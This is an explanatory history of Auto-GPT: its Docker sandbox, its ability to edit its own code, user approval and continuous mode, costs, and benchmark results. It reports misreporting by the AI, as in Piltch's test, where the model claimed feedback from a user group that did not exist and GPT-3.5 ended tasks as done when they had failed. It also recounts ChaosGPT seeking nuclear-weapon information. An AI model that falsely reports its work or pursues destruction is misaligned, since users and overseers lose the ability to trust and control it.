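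Scripts that Auto-GPT ran could read the workspace but not write to it, so they could print text but not save a chart or a table of data there. The container had only Python's standard library, so any script that needed another package would fail. Auto-GPT set no time limit on scripts, so one with an endless loop would hold up the agent until the user intervened.

Users could also run Auto-GPT itself inside Docker, in which case it ran scripts in its own container instead of starting a second one. These scripts could write to the workspace and read the user's API keys, which the recommended set-up passed into that container. The notes for version 0.4.1 list running Python within a Docker installation as new, so it had probably not worked reliably before. A separate command, off by default, could run any command-line instruction without the protection of a new container.

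Auto-GPT's "analyze_code", "improve_code" and "write_tests" commands each sent the model a description of an imaginary Python function, such as one that takes code and returns suggestions, and asked it to write what that function would return. They did not run any code. The main model could do the same work in its own reply and save it with "write_to_file". In version 0.4.3, the project removed all three, along with other commands it considered redundant or better suited to plugins.

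### What "self-improve" could mean

Debugging was the most realistic of the abilities that Richards expected from code execution. The model could write a script, run it, read the error message and write a corrected version. In Abid's copy, it had to save each corrected version under a new file name, which was clumsy, and it could lose track of the original script once the script dropped out of the prompt.

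Auto-GPT could work on its own code in a similar way. Its source files were outside the workspace, but the model could copy the project's public repository into it and edit the Python files there. The edits would not affect the running program until a person installed the edited copy and restarted it. The agent had no general way to test whether the new version was better.

Editing Auto-GPT's code might improve its prompt or memory, but the same model would still choose each step. Version 0.4.3 also limited the program's ability to change its own environment by blocking it from writing to *Dockerfile* and *docker-compose.yml*, two of the files that define its Docker container.

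## User approval, unattended running and test results

By default, Auto-GPT stopped before every command and waited for its user's approval, although the project described it in an early README as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously".

### The approval step

On each turn the program displayed the model's thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism, followed by the proposed command and its arguments. At first the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" to continue or "exit" to stop. A later README listed more choices:

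| What the user typed | What the program did |
|---|---|
| y | Ran the proposed command |
| y -N (for example, y -5) | Ran N commands in a row, starting with this one, without asking again |
| n | Closed |
| Any other text | Skipped the command and passed the text to the model as a comment |

The user could learn the most about what would happen from the arguments. To save a file, for instance, the model had to supply the file's whole text, so the user could read it before the program saved it.

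When a user responded to a proposed command with a comment, the program dropped the command and put the comment in the message history in place of the command's result. The model received the comment before choosing again. A user who liked the command but wanted to add a detail had to hope the model would propose it again. Like any other message, the comment could no longer be included in the prompt after a few turns.

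The system prompt also included the constraint "No user assistance", under which the model was supposed to choose steps that did not depend on a person's help. The user could still veto those steps, because the approval check was ordinary code that ran after the model had replied. None of the standard commands let the model ask the user a question. It could have written one among its thoughts, and the user could have answered with a comment, but the prompt discouraged this.

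### Continuous mode

Continuous mode removed the approval step. In the README, the developers called it "potentially dangerous" and did not recommend it. They warned that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Users could stop it from the keyboard, and the April version also let them limit the number of turns.

Auto-GPT could plausibly run forever, because the model had to determine when it had finished and a goal such as increasing one's net worth has no obvious end. The README advised users to set spending limits with OpenAI and to use a virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the real one) for tasks that needed high security. Its disclaimer made users responsible for whatever the agent did.

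Richards and Nakajima, the creator of BabyAGI, said agents like theirs still needed human supervision. Auto-GPT's default settings reflected this better than BabyAGI's. Avram Piltch, who tried both programs for Tom's Hardware in April 2023, found that BabyAGI never asked for permission and kept going until he stopped it.

The best-known experiment in running Auto-GPT unattended was ChaosGPT, an instance that a user told to destroy humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets about people.

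Approval was also a limited safeguard, because users could block a command but could not rely on the model's account of one they approved. When Piltch had Auto-GPT write a Windows tutorial, the model generated a step for testing a draft on a sample group of users. Piltch approved it out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the output stated that the tutorial had been refined "based on the feedback received", although there was no group and no feedback.

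### Was it too autonomous to be useful?

Piltch's most successful session took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page website for an invented company, Geek-in-Chief Designs. The home page described a "team of experienced developers" that did not exist. The privacy policy listed personal information the company might collect, although Piltch had specified that it did not collect or sell user data.

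Piltch argued that a human designer would have come back with questions. Auto-GPT asked none, and he concluded that such agents might be too autonomous to be useful. He also wrote that there was "no chance to intervene" until the agent had completed all its tasks.

The second complaint was wrong, at least for the versions with a comment option. Piltch described the approval prompt and its "y -N" setting, and in the April program the user could also enter feedback at that prompt. He could have typed in more facts about the company, or objected to the privacy policy when he noticed the mistake. If he approved many steps at once, he could not do this until they had run.

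Piltch's first complaint holds up better. The comment option helped only if the user noticed what information the model lacked, and the user might not know until a bad page appeared. It also required reading dozens of proposals closely, which is a lot of work for someone using a program to save effort. A command that let the model ask the user questions would have solved much of this problem. Piltch knew the missing information about Geek-in-Chief Designs, but web searches would not have found it.

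Other early trials were no more encouraging. Will Knight of *Wired* asked Auto-GPT to find a public figure's email address, but it didn't find the right one. *On AutoGPT*, a 2023 essay, mentions reports that people found it useful for market research but concludes that it had otherwise accomplished almost nothing. These are anecdotes, and users who post about a new program are not a random sample.

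### What a run cost

In spring 2023 OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to the standard GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. A step that nearly filled the context window, with 7,000 tokens in and 500 out, would therefore have cost:

7 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.24

A step in the April program cost less, because the input could not exceed about 3,000 tokens. The default model, GPT-3.5, was also far cheaper, at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens.

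| Set-up | Tokens in | Tokens out | One step | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April program with GPT-3.5 (default) | 3,000 | 500 | $0.007 | $0.35 |
| April program with GPT-4 | 3,000 | 500 | $0.12 | $6 |
| GPT-4 with a nearly full context window | 7,000 | 500 | $0.24 | $12 |

Piltch's remark that a request might use "only part of a penny" fits the default model, GPT-3.5. The early README's figure of up to $20 for a full day of development fits GPT-4 better, since in the April program $20 would pay for about 170 steps with GPT-4 but nearly 3,000 with GPT-3.5.

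These sums leave out the extra calls that some commands made. Summarizing a web page of 40,000 characters meant sending about 10,000 tokens to GPT-3.5, which cost two cents or slightly more. Twenty such pages would have more than doubled the bill for a fifty-step run at the default settings, but would have made little difference to the bill for a run with GPT-4.

A run was therefore cheap with the weaker model and moderately expensive with GPT-4. The README's description of Auto-GPT as "quite expensive to run" best fits runs that used GPT-4 or got stuck repeating steps, each of which the user paid for.

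### Shopping and household tasks

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) reported one of the first controlled tests. It compared four language models in an Auto-GPT-style loop on two kinds of task.

The first test used WebShop, a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million real products. The agent received a request, such as a faux-leather folding storage box of a certain size and price, and had to search, click and buy. It succeeded only if the product, its features, the chosen options and the price all matched the request. To save money, the researchers used only the first 50 requests.

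The second was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated home, where a typical task is to heat a mug and put it on the countertop. They used 134 games. For comparison, they included smaller models built for each task, which had learned by imitating examples.

| Decision-maker | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
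| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT with GPT-4 outperformed the specialized models. The ALFWorld results support this convincingly, since GPT-4 won 65 games to the specialized model's 41 and was allowed fewer steps. Auto-GPT's lead on WebShop is unconvincing because 1.3 percentage points over 50 requests is less than one purchase, and the imitation model did better on a measure that gave partial credit. However, the imitation model was allowed up to 100 steps per request, while Auto-GPT was allowed 20.

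The researchers also gave each model one to three examples of how to use the commands, because instructions without examples worked poorly. Ordinary Auto-GPT users got no such examples, so the results probably overstate how well the program worked for them.

With GPT-3.5, the agent completed 87% of the ALFWorld games but succeeded in only 7.5%. "Completed" seems to mean that the agent ended the game as if it had finished. If so, a user who left the agent running unattended with GPT-3.5 would have had little reason to trust that a finished task had succeeded.

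The same study tested something similar to the comment option by adding suggestions from the imitation model to the prompt in some runs and asking the language model to use its own judgement. Five suggestions per step raised GPT-4's success rate in WebShop from 24% to 32%. In ALFWorld, where the suggestions were often repetitive and misleading, a single suggestion raised GPT-4's success rate slightly, to 51.5%, but cut GPT-3.5's from 7.5% to 3%. GPT-4 was evidently better at ignoring bad advice. Human comments might have had a different effect.

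*AutoGen* (2023), a paper on a competing agent framework, reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the instructions for MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks in a web browser.

### Auto-GPT on GAIA

In November 2023, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious to answer, such as how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Each question has one short, checkable answer. Level 1 questions need few steps and at most one tool, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

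The researchers ran Auto-GPT with GPT-4, so the GPT-3.5 default does not explain these scores. One of the researchers, Craig Swift, worked for the AutoGPT project.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per question, Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
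| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

Auto-GPT's percentages correspond to 21 correct answers at Level 1 and one at Level 2, or 22 of 466 questions. GPT-4 alone averaged about 20 correct answers. Auto-GPT therefore gained roughly two answers from searching and browsing, and it took longer per question than a person.

Mialon and colleagues call Auto-GPT's results disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but their figures show Auto-GPT ahead there. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent framework, lists similar scores, with Auto-GPT at 15.05% and GPT-4 at 9.68%. The mistake is probably in the researchers' description rather than their figures. Still, Auto-GPT's Level 1 lead of about eight questions could be luck, especially as the researchers ran GPT-4 three times and apparently ran Auto-GPT only once.

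The other two rows also need care. The researchers picked GPT-4's plugins (add-on tools in ChatGPT) by hand for each question, so a person did part of the agent's job. The human score came from paid annotators who checked the questions, and it was helped by the researchers repairing or removing questions on which the annotators disagreed. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap between 92% for people overall and 5% for Auto-GPT.

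Later agents have done far better. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports that an agent called Omne answered 40.5% of GAIA's hidden test questions, then the highest score, and 46.1% of the public validation questions. A year later, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8% on the validation questions, with Claude Opus 4. That run cost about $666 for 165 questions, or about $4 each, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got one fewer right for $122. Models have improved a great deal since, so 64.8% is best treated as a minimum for 2026.

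### Was the loop or the model the weak part?

In one of the two tests from 2023, Yang and colleagues kept Auto-GPT's loop the same and changed the model. The success rate in ALFWorld rose from 7.5% with GPT-3.5, the April program's default, to 48.5% with GPT-4.

Mialon and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with plugins instead of Auto-GPT. It answered about 68 questions, three times as many as it did inside Auto-GPT. Some of that advantage came from having a person choose the plugins, and the tools were different. But GPT-4 could evidently do more with tools than it did inside Auto-GPT, so Auto-GPT's loop was also weak.

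Vicuna scored zero because it could not produce replies in the format the loop required. It might have done better in a loop with a simpler format.

Newer models can do well in much simpler loops. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a 2025 program for fixing software bugs, is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is the command line. It has no embeddings, sub-agents or required self-criticism. With the best models of 2025, it solved roughly two thirds to three quarters of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Much of Auto-GPT's machinery was evidently unnecessary for fixing bugs once the model was good enough.

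This does not mean that Auto-GPT's loop would have worked well with a better model. Newer models have far larger context windows, so a program can often send the whole history and avoid the memory problems Auto-GPT had. Their developers have also trained them to use tools over many steps, so the model now handles some of what the loop did. Fixing a bug is also a much better-defined goal than building a profitable business.

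The surrounding program can still matter, too. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, ran the same models in three agent programs on ten long scenarios, such as building a game:

| Model | Researchers' own program | Anthropic's agent kit | OpenAI's agent kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |

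Gemini's score barely changed, while Claude's was 24 points higher in Anthropic's kit than in OpenAI's. Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had tuned the model and its kit to each other. The comparison used only ten scenarios, and all three programs are far more capable than Auto-GPT, so it cannot show how much Auto-GPT's loop reduced GPT-4's performance.

A direct test would run the original GPT-4 and a current model on the same tasks with the same tools, each in both Auto-GPT's loop and a simple modern one. The original GPT-4 has been withdrawn, so only the current model's runs are still easy to do.
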